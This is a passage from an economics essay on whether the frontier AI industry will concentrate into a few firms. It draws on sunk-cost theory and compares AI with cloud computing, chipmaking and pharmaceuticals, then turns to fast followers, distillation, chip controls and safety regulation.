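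Both formulas treat F as given, which makes sense for a ping-pong factory. John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that in many industries the firms choose F. A soft drinks maker can spend more on advertising, and a drug company can spend more on research. Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost, because competition inside the industry determines its size.

The amount a lab will spend on fixed costs rises with the market. Suppose a lab thinks a better model would win it an extra 5% of sales, and it keeps 40% of each sale after paying to run the model. In a $50 billion market, the better model is worth $1 billion a year. If the market grows to $200 billion, the same improvement is worth $4 billion, so the lab can justify spending four times as much. Its rivals do the same calculation, so fixed costs quadruple along with the market, and there is still room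 for only four firms.

Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries across six countries. Industries with little advertising, such as flour, could be much more fragmented in larger national markets, but those with heavy advertising, such as soft drinks, stayed fairly concentrated even in the largest markets.

The theory depends on buyers choosing products for their quality. If few customers care about an improvement, spending more on it doesn't win a large share of the market, and firms have no reason to keep raising their budgets. Business buyers of AI seem to care about quality, since they pay far more per token for closed models than for open-weight ones.

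### Cloud computing, 2006 to 2026

Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006 through Amazon Web Services (AWS). Analysts divide the market into infrastructure (raw processing, storage and networking) and platform services (ready-made tools for building and running applications).

Entering the cloud infrastructure market is expensive because a provider has to build data centers and networks and fill them with servers before it has customers. It can recover little of this money if it leaves. Larger providers also have lower average costs. Customers prefer a provider with a wide range of services, so a newcomer has to build many products at once. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans puts infrastructure spending by the four biggest cloud companies at about $400 billion in 2025, with plans for at least $650 billion in 2026.

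In 2012 it was unclear which companies would pay these fixed costs. Synergy Research Group's *IaaS and PaaS revenues growing at 65% per year* (2012) put AWS's share of the infrastructure market at 34% and described phone companies hurrying to catch up. The phone companies had money, networks and corporate customers, but none had even 2% of the market in 2026, so money alone was evidently not enough.

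By 2016 AWS seemed to be winning the market by a wide margin. It had 45% of public infrastructure services, more than twice the share of the next three providers combined, according to Synergy Research Group's *Amazon Dominates Public IaaS and Ahead in PaaS* (2016). Microsoft, Google and IBM were growing faster, but they were taking share from smaller providers rather than from AWS.

The table combines shares from five reports, four by Synergy Research Group and one by Haranas that uses the firm's figures. AWS's 2012 share of infrastructure and platform services combined comes from *Cloud Boom Continues as Quarterly IaaS/PaaS Revenues Exceed $2B* (2013), and the late 2016 shares come from *Microsoft, Google and IBM Public Cloud Surge* (2017). The next two rows use *Amazon, Microsoft & Google Grab the Big Numbers* (2021) and *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The latest figures come from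 Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

| Date | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | HHI, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 27% | not given | not given | 729 |
| Late 2016 | over 40% | 23% together with Google and IBM | see Microsoft | 1,776 |
| Third quarter of 2021 | 33% | 20% | 10% | 1,589 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 1,410 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 1,293 |

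The rows aren't strictly comparable. The first two leave out clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer, which the later ones include, so part of AWS's fall after 2016 comes from the change in definition. Synergy Research Group also changed how it counts Microsoft, according to a footnote in its *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*. AWS's fall from 33% to 26% since 2021 is more reliable, though Microsoft's figures may still not be comparable across those years.

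The big three cloud providers had 61% of the market in 2026, and the other 39% of spending went to smaller firms. Counting the nine largest providers, the HHI is about 1,350, which is equivalent to more than seven equal firms and well below the 1,800 that marks a highly concentrated market.

Between 2012 and 2026 the market grew roughly a hundredfold, from about $1.4 billion a quarter to $168 billion. If fixed costs had stayed the same and the market had room for four firms in 2012, Cournot's formula would give room for 49 in 2026. The number of firms with more than 10% of the market rose only from one, or possibly two, to three. Sutton's theory fits this much better than the assumption of constant fixed costs, although much data center spending adds capacity for more customers and so isn't a fixed cost.

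The market is also less settled than it looked. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier and AWS's 39% higher. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, entered Synergy's top ten for the first time, with 2% and 3% of the market. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

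### Returns and switching in cloud computing

An industry with few firms can still have low profits, as the railroads and airlines showed. The evidence on cloud computing profits is good, because the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could require companies to hand over internal data. Its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) concluded that competition was not working well.

In infrastructure services across the UK and the European Economic Area, Microsoft and AWS each had between 30% and 40% of the market in 2024, and Google had between 5% and 10%. The HHI was therefore at least 1,825, so the narrower market the CMA examined is highly concentrated, even though Synergy's worldwide market is not. In platform services, Microsoft had 20% to 30% and AWS had 10% to 20%.

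Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years, but the CMA's *Appendix E Profitability analysis* explains that Google's cloud returns had historically been negative and could have exceeded the cost of capital for 18 months at most. The free-entry formula assumes that every firm covers its fixed costs, but for most of its history, cloud computing seems to have supported two profitable large firms and a third whose owner could cover the losses with money from its advertising business.

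The CMA blamed the high returns on concentration, barriers to entry and the difficulty of switching provider. Fewer than 1% of customers switch in a year. Providers charge fees for moving data to another cloud (egress fees), which weigh most on smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. Providers' services also work differently, so customers who move have to rebuild software and retrain staff. Large customers often use more than one cloud, but most of their spending stays with a main provider. The CMA found that neither discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount nor free credits for new customers harmed competition at the time.

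Part of Microsoft's position in cloud computing came from its server software. Many companies need Windows Server and SQL Server, and Microsoft sometimes charged AWS and Google more for them than it charged its own cloud customers. This made rival clouds more expensive for anyone who relied on Microsoft's products.

The CMA calculated, as an illustration, that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year. It recommended that its board investigate Microsoft and AWS under new powers over digital markets. Instead of opening the investigation, the board accepted voluntary promises on egress fees and compatibility, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments*.

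High fixed costs probably explain why there are so few large cloud providers, but much of their profit seems to come from customers who can't easily leave. Multi-homing on Ramp and quick swings in API shares suggest that AI customers are much less tied to one supplier, so AI could have high fixed costs without locked-in customers.

The case record dates the market from 2006:

| Age | Date | Leader's share | Firms above 10% |
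|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 2012 | AWS, 27% | 1, possibly 2 |
| 10 years | Late 2016 | AWS, over 40% | Probably 2 |
| 20 years | Third quarter of 2026 | AWS, 26% | 3 |

AWS still leads, although its lead has shrunk. The 2012 count is uncertain because Salesforce, the leader in platform services, was close to the threshold. The 2016 count relies on Synergy Research Group's *Amazon Leads; Microsoft, IBM & Google Chase; Others Trail* (2016), in which AWS was almost three times the size of its nearest rival. That implies a share of about 13% for the rival. The ten-year row most closely matches the AI market at the end of 2031. Someone forecasting in 2016 from that row alone could easily have expected a near-monopoly by 2026.

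### Amodei's argument

Amodei compared AI to cloud computing in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how AI labs would make money (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He said that monopolies like Facebook usually come from network effects, while markets with a few firms come from high costs of entry. He argued that a challenger to the big cloud providers would need perhaps $100 billion and the skill to run such a business, and that its entry would lower everyone's profits, including its own. He expects the same in AI, with "three, maybe four" firms.

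Amodei also expects AI companies to make profits. In a Cournot market, a few firms acting independently don't drive margins to zero, and he thinks models differ from each other more than clouds do. For example, he said different models are good at different types of coding. He has an obvious interest in this forecast, because it describes a future in which Anthropic is profitable and regulators have no monopoly to break up.

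Just over a year earlier, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) had found something closer to Bertrand competition, with the best models nearly interchangeable. In blind comparisons, people preferred OpenAI's top model to Google's only about 55% of the time. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models, and OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in less than 20 months. Sixteen labs had passed the original GPT-4, which had been far ahead of everything else a year before.

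Even so, Korinek and Vipra expected pressure toward concentration, because the economics of training favor large firms. Training costs the same however many people use the model, which creates economies of scale. The same model can also edit text, plan a holiday and check code, which creates economies of scope. A firm that serves many industries with one model spreads its fixed cost over all of them, so a specialist has trouble competing on cost. If this is right, models that differ in style may not be able to divide the market into separate niches.

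On margins, the evidence since then favors Amodei over strict Bertrand pricing. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33% in 2025. This is the share of revenue left after paying for the computing power that runs the models, including for free ChatGPT users. OpenAI reportedly spent about $4.5 billion serving paying users, against revenue of $13.1 billion, so its margin on them was about 66%. These figures cover the whole company, and API margins may be lower.

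Cournot competition also describes labs' behavior reasonably well. Amodei told Patel that a lab decides how much computing power to buy before it knows how much demand there will be. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that first build capacity and then compete on price can end up with Cournot's prices, because a firm gains little from cutting its price if it can't serve the extra customers. This should hold as long as chips are scarce. With plenty of spare capacity, price wars would become more likely.

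### One training run and a year of research

Patel objected that the three leading labs were losing money. Amodei replied with a hypothetical example that separates a model's profit from the company's. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $4 billion the next year, when running it costs another $1 billion, so the model makes $2 billion. If the company also spends $10 billion that year training the next model, it loses money overall. Amodei expects the losses to end when training budgets stop growing so fast.

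Goldstein and Salib use the cost of training one model as the fixed cost. They compare that cost, $1 billion, with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion and conclude that it doesn't keep competitors out. They acknowledge that frontier labs lose money, and attribute this mostly to heavy investment in research and growth. But a lab that stopped investing would soon have an outdated model and, as Patel put it, only a couple of months of profit. If a firm must keep paying for research to stay in the market, that research belongs in the entry formula as part of its fixed cost.

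Training a model can cost far less than a lab's annual research and development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice training might use 40% of that. At those rates, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Sevilla and colleagues, or roughly a hundred times as much. These are different companies, and the chip price is a guess, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

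The cost of the final training run excludes failed experiments, smaller test runs, and researchers' salaries. Kaplan attributes most of the recent progress in capabilities to better algorithms but still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A new competitor therefore can't catch up just by paying for one large training run. It can often copy others' findings cheaply, but it needs its own research program to stay at the frontier.

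Sevilla and colleagues tested whether such a program pays for itself. They counted all of OpenAI's revenue from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model, because the company doesn't publish revenue by model.

| OpenAI during GPT-5's four months | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing power to run models | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | $2 billion |
| Staff, marketing and administration, excluding research | $1.7 billion |
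| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

The gross profit covered only 40% of the research bill. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to pay for its development, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Sevilla and colleagues built these estimates from press reports, not audited accounts, and their choice of four months of research is arbitrary. A longer period would increase the shortfall, but some of the research will also help later models, so not all of it should be charged to GPT-5. Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

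Amodei's arithmetic implies that, ignoring salaries and other costs, a lab makes a profit if the share of its computing power used for research is smaller than its gross margin. In his example, a lab buys $100 billion of computing power and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. Its gross margin is 67%, above the 50% share used for research, and it makes $50 billion. With a margin of 30%, like OpenAI's during the GPT-5 period, the $50 billion of computing power used to serve customers would bring in $71 billion, and the lab would lose $29 billion.

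Amodei doesn't think labs will escape high fixed costs by cutting research to a small part of their budgets. Returns to training are roughly logarithmic, so each equal step in capability takes a multiple of the previous spending. A lab that puts everything into research therefore runs into diminishing returns, while one that puts in almost nothing falls behind. He guesses that the balance is near half of the budget, and almost certainly between 10% and 90%. This is Sutton's theory in different words. If every lab spends a steady fraction of its business on research, fixed costs grow in step with the market, so market growth doesn't make room for more labs.

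The fixed-sales version of the formula gives a rough estimate of that number. Menlo Ventures' figures imply that frontier labs were receiving business revenue at an annual rate of about $122 billion in September 2026. If staying at the frontier cost $15 billion a year, as OpenAI's research did in 2025, the market would have room for √(122/15), or 2.9 firms. If the cost had doubled since then, it would have room for 2.0. The calculation leaves out consumer subscriptions, which would raise both estimates, and treats the firms as identical, which they aren't. It also assumes that investors insist on breaking even now. In 2025 they didn't, so some labs may exist only because their investors expect a far larger market.

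### Aircraft and chip factories

Cloud computing may lead forecasters to underestimate concentration in AI if the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than the market. Evans suggests comparing AI to airliners and chip manufacturing, two industries without network effects in which each generation is harder and more expensive to develop than the last. Both once had dozens of companies at the cutting edge. Boeing and Airbus now make almost all large airliners, and TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips.

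Rock's law is the observation that the cost of a state-of-the-art chip factory doubles about every four years. In *The Intelligence Consolidation*, the blogger tmychow puts the cost at about $4 million in the late 1960s and $20 billion or more today. In the early 2000s, 26 manufacturers could make 130-nanometer chips, which were then advanced. By 2020, only three could make 7-nanometer chips.

Rock's law alone can't explain such a steep fall. In Cournot's formula, the number of firms falls from 26 to 3 only if fixed costs grow about 46 times as much as the market. Doubling every four years raises fixed costs only about 30-fold over two decades, and demand for chips also grew. Customers who wanted the fastest chips probably also moved to whoever had the best process, so a company that fell behind lost the sales it needed to pay for the next factory. The same could happen to an AI lab that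 misses a generation, since its revenue pays for its next round of research.

Costs at the AI frontier have risen faster than Rock's law. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier training runs roughly tripled every year for 15 years, and note that if the trend continued, models would cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. tmychow projects a lower cost of about $19 billion for a training run in 2028, but that run would require a data center costing $152 billion to $304 billion. A data center at the low end of that range would take all of Microsoft's cash plus a year of its free cash flow. Given Kaplan's figures, both projections look too steep for single runs. Research budgets are a better guide to costs, and Korinek and Vipra point out that no cost can grow faster than the economy forever.

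Growth in costs affects the number of firms only relative to growth in sales. Business spending on AI rose 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026, faster than the tripling of training costs. So for now, AI lacks the condition that drove most firms out of the chip industry, which was costs growing faster than sales. That could change quickly if sales growth slows before growth in research budgets does.

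Evans is less confident than Amodei that the surviving firms would make much money. Some of them, such as Google and Meta, could use models mainly to improve other products and sell access at close to marginal cost. A lab with no other business would then face a competitor that doesn't need to recover its research spending from API sales. Google already competed this way in cloud computing, where it lost money for years. The two independent leaders in enterprise APIs, Anthropic and OpenAI, have no advertising business on the scale of Google's or Meta's to cover such losses.

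Amodei raised one objection to his own forecast. If AI models learn to build new models by themselves, the skill that now keeps newcomers out could spread throughout the economy. Patel added that AI research depends on intelligence to an unusual degree, that intelligence would then be abundant, and that algorithmic advances already spread quickly between companies. Even if the work became cheaper, research budgets might not shrink. As long as buyers choose models for their quality, a lab that can do the same research for a tenth of the cost has good reason to do ten times as much, and so do its rivals.

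## Imitation and separate submarkets: pharmaceuticals

If firms spend a steady fraction of their sales on research, market growth should not make room for more firms. Drug companies do spend this way. According to Hall's (2026) *2025 Pharma Statistics*, a yearly compilation of company accounts, 46 large drug companies spent $201 billion on research in 2025, or 20.9% of their sales, compared with 19.6% in 2015. Merck alone spent $15.8 billion, about as much as OpenAI did that year. Yet Eli Lilly, the world's largest drug company, makes only 5.3% of all prescription drug sales.

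### The cost of one new drug

Economists' estimates of the cost of developing a new drug differ by a factor of about three. The best-known high estimate, from *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016), is $2.56 billion per approved drug, in 2013 dollars. Companies paid out $1.40 billion of this. The rest is the cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited for the drug to go on sale. At the 10.5% a year that DiMasi and colleagues assume, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $271 million.

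Most of what companies spend on drug development goes to drugs that fail. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimate the direct cost of developing an approved drug at $173 million. The figure rises to $516 million with the cost of failures included, and to $879 million with the cost of capital as well.

Wouters and colleagues estimated an average cost of $1.34 billion per new drug and a median of $985 million. A review, *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, gives likely reasons why their estimate differs from the DiMasi figure. Wouters and colleagues used public records, which showed research costs for only 63 of the 355 drugs that American regulators approved between 2009 and 2018, and most of those 63 came from small and mid-sized companies. DiMasi and colleagues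 confidentially surveyed ten multinationals. Large companies probably spend more on trials, and the DiMasi team also assumed that more drugs fail.

Neither sample is ideal. Outsiders can't check the survey answers. Drug companies help fund the Tufts University center where DiMasi works, and they have an interest in high estimates because they use research costs to defend their prices. A few very expensive drugs also raise the averages. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, found an average of $1.31 billion and a median of $708 million for 38 drugs approved in 2019. Excluding two of those drugs lowered the average by about a quarter.

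By any of these figures, a company can enter the industry with one drug for roughly $1 billion to $3 billion, spread over about a decade, whereas a frontier AI lab may spend $15 billion a year.

### Why nobody dominates

Lilly's share of the world market is barely above AbbVie's 5.0% and Johnson & Johnson's 4.9%. The top 20 companies together have 67%. These shares give an HHI between 261 and 298, equivalent to a market of 34 to 38 equal-sized firms. Hall leaves out the large Chinese companies for lack of consistent data, but they would have to be enormous to change the result much.

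The entry formula from the cloud computing case gives a very different number, about 12 firms. That is √(1,225/8.6), where $1,225 billion is world sales in 2025 and $8.6 billion is the average research spending of the top 20 companies.

Sutton explained the gap in *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) by asking what happens when one firm greatly outspends the others. If 50 equal firms each have 2% of a market's sales and spend a fifth of their revenue on research, each spends 0.4% of the market's sales. One of them then spends ten times as much, or 4%. If all buyers want the same kind of product and the better version wins 30% of them, a 40% margin gives the firm a profit, before research spending, of 12% of the market's sales. That is three times what the research cost. Its rivals have to match the spending or leave, and the market concentrates.

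If the same market is instead divided into 20 diseases of equal size, with each firm working on one, a drug that wins 30% of one disease wins 1.5% of all sales. The firm makes 0.6% on it, far too little to cover research costs of 4%. Spreading the money over all 20 diseases wouldn't help, because the firm would spend only 0.2% on each, half of what its specialized rivals spend.

Sutton tested the idea on American industries that do a lot of research, by measuring how much of each industry's sales came from its largest product group. Industries with one main product were concentrated, while those with many products could be fragmented. One example was flowmeters, which measure how fast a liquid or gas moves through a pipe. Flowmeters use several unrelated technologies, so a company that leads in one has little advantage in the others.

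### Two firms in one class

Drugs for the same disease compete for the same patients, so a single class can be very concentrated. The clearest recent example is the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, which mimic a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. Hall lists the sales of Lilly, which sells Mounjaro, Zepbound and Trulicity, and Denmark's Novo Nordisk, which sells Ozempic, Wegovy, Rybelsus and Victoza.

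| GLP-1 drugs, worldwide | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | $11.5 billion | $75.8 billion |
| Novo Nordisk | 56% | 46% |
| Lilly | 44% | 54% |
| HHI | about 5,070 | about 5,030 |

Sales rose 6.6-fold and the market leader changed, but the number of firms stayed at two. Hall counts only these two companies' drugs, but other sellers have a very small share. In the United States, the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development gives Lilly 60.5% and Novo Nordisk 39.1%, leaving 0.4% for other sellers. HIV treatment is also concentrated. Gilead's Biktarvy alone has over 52% of the American market, according to PharmaCompass' *Top Pharma Companies & Drugs in 2025*, so the HHI is above 2,700.

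Lilly's GLP-1 drugs bring in 63% of its revenue but only 3.3% of the industry's. If Lilly drove Novo Nordisk out of the GLP-1 market and took all the sales, its share of the world's drug sales would rise to 8.2%.

Only two companies sell GLP-1 drugs, probably more because of the time it takes to develop a drug than the cost. A drug takes about ten years on average from discovery to launch, according to Hall, and GLP-1 sales passed $20 billion only in 2022. A company that started then from nothing will have little to sell before the early 2030s. Development costs can't explain the lack of competitors, because a few billion dollars is little next to $76 billion in annual sales.

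### Patents and generic drugs

A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and half of that time has often passed before the drug goes on sale. A patent on one molecule doesn't stop a rival from treating the same disease with another. Novo Nordisk had patents on semaglutide, the substance in Ozempic and Wegovy, but Lilly overtook it with tirzepatide, the substance in Mounjaro and Zepbound.

When a patent expires, other companies can sell generics, which are copies with the same active ingredient. Their makers only have to show that the copy delivers the drug into the blood in the same way, without repeating the large trials. Economists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated in 2019 that a generic with one maker sells for about 39% less than the brand did before generics arrived. With two makers the discount is 54%, with four it is 79%, and with six or more it is over 95%.

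Big drug companies survive imitation by having the next drug ready. AbbVie's Humira, which treats autoimmune disorders, was the world's best-selling drug until Merck's Keytruda passed it in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lilly’s Mounjaro Overtakes Merck’s Keytruda as Top-Selling Drug* (2026). Humira has since lost sales to near-copies, but in the United States a newer AbbVie drug, Skyrizi, more than made up the loss. AbbVie is still the largest seller there, with 8.35% of the market.

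### The case record at both levels

The prescription drug industry is too old for comparable five-year and ten-year entries, so the record uses three recent dates. The first GLP-1 drug, Byetta, went on sale in 2005, which makes the class 20 years old in 2025.

| Market | Date | Leader's share | Firms above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prescription drugs | 2015 | Novartis, 5.5% | 0 |
| All prescription drugs | 2020 | Novartis, 5.3% | 0 |
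| All prescription drugs | 2025 | Lilly, 5.3% | 0 |
| GLP-1 drugs, age 15 | 2020 | Novo Nordisk, 56% | 2 |
| GLP-1 drugs, age 20 | 2025 | Lilly, 54% | 2 |

Novartis lost first place partly because it spun off its generics business, Sandoz, in 2023. Lilly rose from 13th place in 2015, mostly because of one drug class. Copying didn't end the leader's position in either market. Mergers also haven't produced a dominant company, although takeovers have reduced the 109 companies in Hall's 40 years of data to 46. Pfizer grew through mergers, but its market share fell from 5.5% in 2015 to 4.1% in 2025.

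A forecaster would expect an HHI of about 300 by comparing AI with the whole drug industry, or about 5,000 by comparing it with GLP-1 drugs. The HHI for enterprise spending on model APIs was about 4,070 in September 2026, but could fall if the market splits up.

### Does one model serve every market?

AI would resemble the whole drug industry if coding, consumer chat and science were separate markets, so that research on one did little to increase sales in the others. There is some evidence for this. ChatGPT leads among consumers while Anthropic leads in API spending, and half of the businesses that pay for AI on Ramp pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. Goldstein and Salib argue that differences between models make a monopoly less likely. Claude may write better code while ChatGPT solves a math problem that Claude can't, and some customers will keep paying for both.

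They also describe a change in training that could divide the market further. Labs now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. Engineers have to build these problems separately for each field, and coding exercises do little to teach a model tax law.

But an AI model's skill in one field carries over to others much more than a diabetes drug helps against cancer. The Chinese lab Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, so most of the improvement came from training on other material. Hacking is close to programming, so this test probably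 overstates how much a better coding model helps in fields such as companionship or legal drafting.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a specialized model that predicts the shapes of proteins, and academics soon followed it with their own, RoseTTAFold. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj note in *Old Moats for New Models* that a small team could compete because the training data were mostly public and the users were experts. Those conditions don't hold in the market for general models.

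Coding would be a large submarket even if it were separate. Menlo Ventures' figures imply that businesses spend about $34 billion a year on AI coding tools, or 19% of their AI spending, whereas GLP-1 drugs make up 6% of drug sales. A lab that dominated only coding would be one of the largest in the AI industry. Since the same few labs also lead in almost everything else, AI currently looks much more like one class of drugs than like the whole drug industry.

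### Imitability and complementary assets

Imitability is how quickly and cheaply rivals can match an innovation. In 1986 the economist David Teece argued that inventors often lose the profits from easily imitated inventions to whoever owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things a company needs to sell the invention, such as factories, distribution and a trusted brand. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner but left the business within a decade, because competitors such as General Electric already had the sales and service networks that hospitals relied on. Owning complementary assets can also protect a company after its patents expire. Azoulay and colleagues point out that Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate synthetic insulin more than 20 years after the patents on it expired.

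They apply Teece's theory to AI and predict a concentrated market. Patents do little to protect models, and they expect that secrecy won't keep rivals out for long. But they list six complementary assets that large companies could control:

- computing power and the software to train on it
- the capacity to run models for customers
- safety and governance work
- benchmarks
- training data that isn't public
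- data from users

Azoulay and colleagues base their case for easy imitation largely on Meta's Llama. In March 2023, a week after Meta began accepting requests for access, someone leaked the model's weights (its trained parameters). Within a month, outsiders had built several improved versions, and by the end of that year 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were derived from Llama. Customers nevertheless kept buying closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Azoulay and colleagues also concede that labs can protect some knowledge for a while, because much of the craft of training is never written down.

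Some of their assets have turned out to be easier to get than they expected. Computing power is the most expensive, but its owners rent it out. Anthropic reached 55% of API spending while renting most of its computing power from companies that sell competing models. Teece distinguished generic assets, which anyone can buy or rent, from specialized ones, and only the specialized ones protect their owners. Rented chips fall between the two because there aren't enough for everyone.

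Azoulay and colleagues thought one "rogue" giant, most likely Meta, might keep the market open by giving its models away. As of 2026, Chinese labs have taken over that role. Their models account for about 90% of American enterprise spending on open-weight models, and Llama accounts for 7%.

### Fast followers

Goldstein and Salib think followers will always be close enough behind the leaders to prevent them from charging monopoly prices. Better methods halve the cost of training a model of given ability about every eight months. Ability also rises slowly with computing power, so a model slightly worse than the best is much cheaper to train.

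Suppose a model's performance score grows with the tenth root of the computing power used to train it. Doubling the score then takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much computing power. A model that scores 90% as high needs only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, as much.

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model in 2024. V3 performed far better than OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023, which cost over $100 million to train. Critics objected that the $5 million left out research done before the final training run. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now reuse DeepSeek's methods.

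The estimate that followers are about six months behind relies on a 2024 source. The halving of costs doesn't help followers much in that time, since training to the leader's earlier level still costs about 60% of what the leader paid. To spend much less than that, a follower has to accept a weaker model or learn from the leader's work.

The best open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones at the end of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on December 3, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Followers don't always keep their models open. Bloomberg reported that when Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November, the company claimed the model rivaled those of OpenAI and Anthropic but did not release its weights.

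Buyers still pay mostly for frontier models, which is the weak point in the fast-follower argument. Open-weight models account for only 4% of American enterprise spending on models.

Goldstein and Salib could answer that followers hold prices down even when few people buy from them. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 at an eighth of the input price it had charged earlier that year for o3, a less capable model. Competition among the leaders could explain that cut just as well. Thin profits also don't rule out high concentration, as with the railroads. Goldstein and Salib describe one future in which four leading companies sell AI at profit margins of about 1%.

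### Distillation and chips

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives a follower some of the leader's results without the experiments that produced them, much as a generic drug maker avoids the trials. But a generic maker has to wait for a patent to expire, while a distiller can start as soon as the leader's model goes on sale.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

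Nobody outside these companies knows how much they depend on distillation. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), an unnamed American official says that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. If the official is right, followers can stay close but have trouble getting ahead, because once they catch up they have no better model to copy.

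Followers also need chips, and the US government has made these harder to get. Since November 19, 2026, data centers abroad have needed US licenses for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot expects that losing access to this computing power entirely would double the time between its major releases, to a year or more, unnamed sources told The Business Times (November 2026).

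Huawei's chips could replace some of the loss, but Epoch AI (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Computing capacity, the complementary asset that Azoulay and colleagues list first, therefore seems to hold back imitators, and a government now controls part of the access to it. If the lag grows from months to a year, the American leaders will face less pressure on their prices and market shares.

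### Safety rules as a cost of entry

Governments raise the cost of entering the drug industry by requiring trials in people. Clinical development makes up 50% to 58% of the research cost of a new medicine (Simoens and Huys, 2021, *R&D Costs of New Medicines*). The legal requirement accounts for less than that, because companies would run some trials anyway to give doctors the evidence they want.

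Small companies also pay more for the same work. Mulcahy and colleagues found that the smallest fifth of firms spent $11,405 on research per patient-month (one patient's participation in a trial for one month), while the largest fifth spent $6,289. Many small companies therefore sell or license their drugs to large ones. Hall describes this pattern in gene therapy, where small firms often did all the research and trials and then needed a larger partner to reach the market.

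Rules for AI could work in a similar way. Azoulay and colleagues warned that strict safety requirements might strengthen the leaders, as the European privacy law GDPR increased concentration among web service providers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed such requirements for frontier labs, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs and government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

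David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as he had called Amodei's earlier proposals. The charge is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get rules that it can easily follow and smaller competitors can't. Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* column *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Amodei responded in August that Anthropic tries to favor smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets.

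Kahn sides with Amodei and notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules, though he admits that chains probably find it easier to comply. Safety advocates have criticized Anthropic for asking too little. The Next Web reported in October that they called a bill Anthropic circulated in Congress weaker than the main one already there.

The exemptions address the concern about start-ups, but they do little for a company trying to become the fourth or fifth large lab. New York's RAISE Act, for example, covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A 10% share of enterprise API spending was worth $1.25 billion in 2025, so the act would cover every firm large enough to count in the forecast.

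Testing would still be a small expense for companies of that size. If it cost $100 million a year, it would add less than 1% to a $15 billion research budget. A new lab with a $500 million budget would spend a fifth of that budget on testing if the exemptions didn't apply.

Waiting periods could reduce concentration. If a follower is 180 days behind and only the leader has to wait 90 days, the follower could halve the gap. A follower that depends on distillation couldn't do this, because it can't copy a model the leader hasn't built yet.

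## Data feedback loops and default settings: web search

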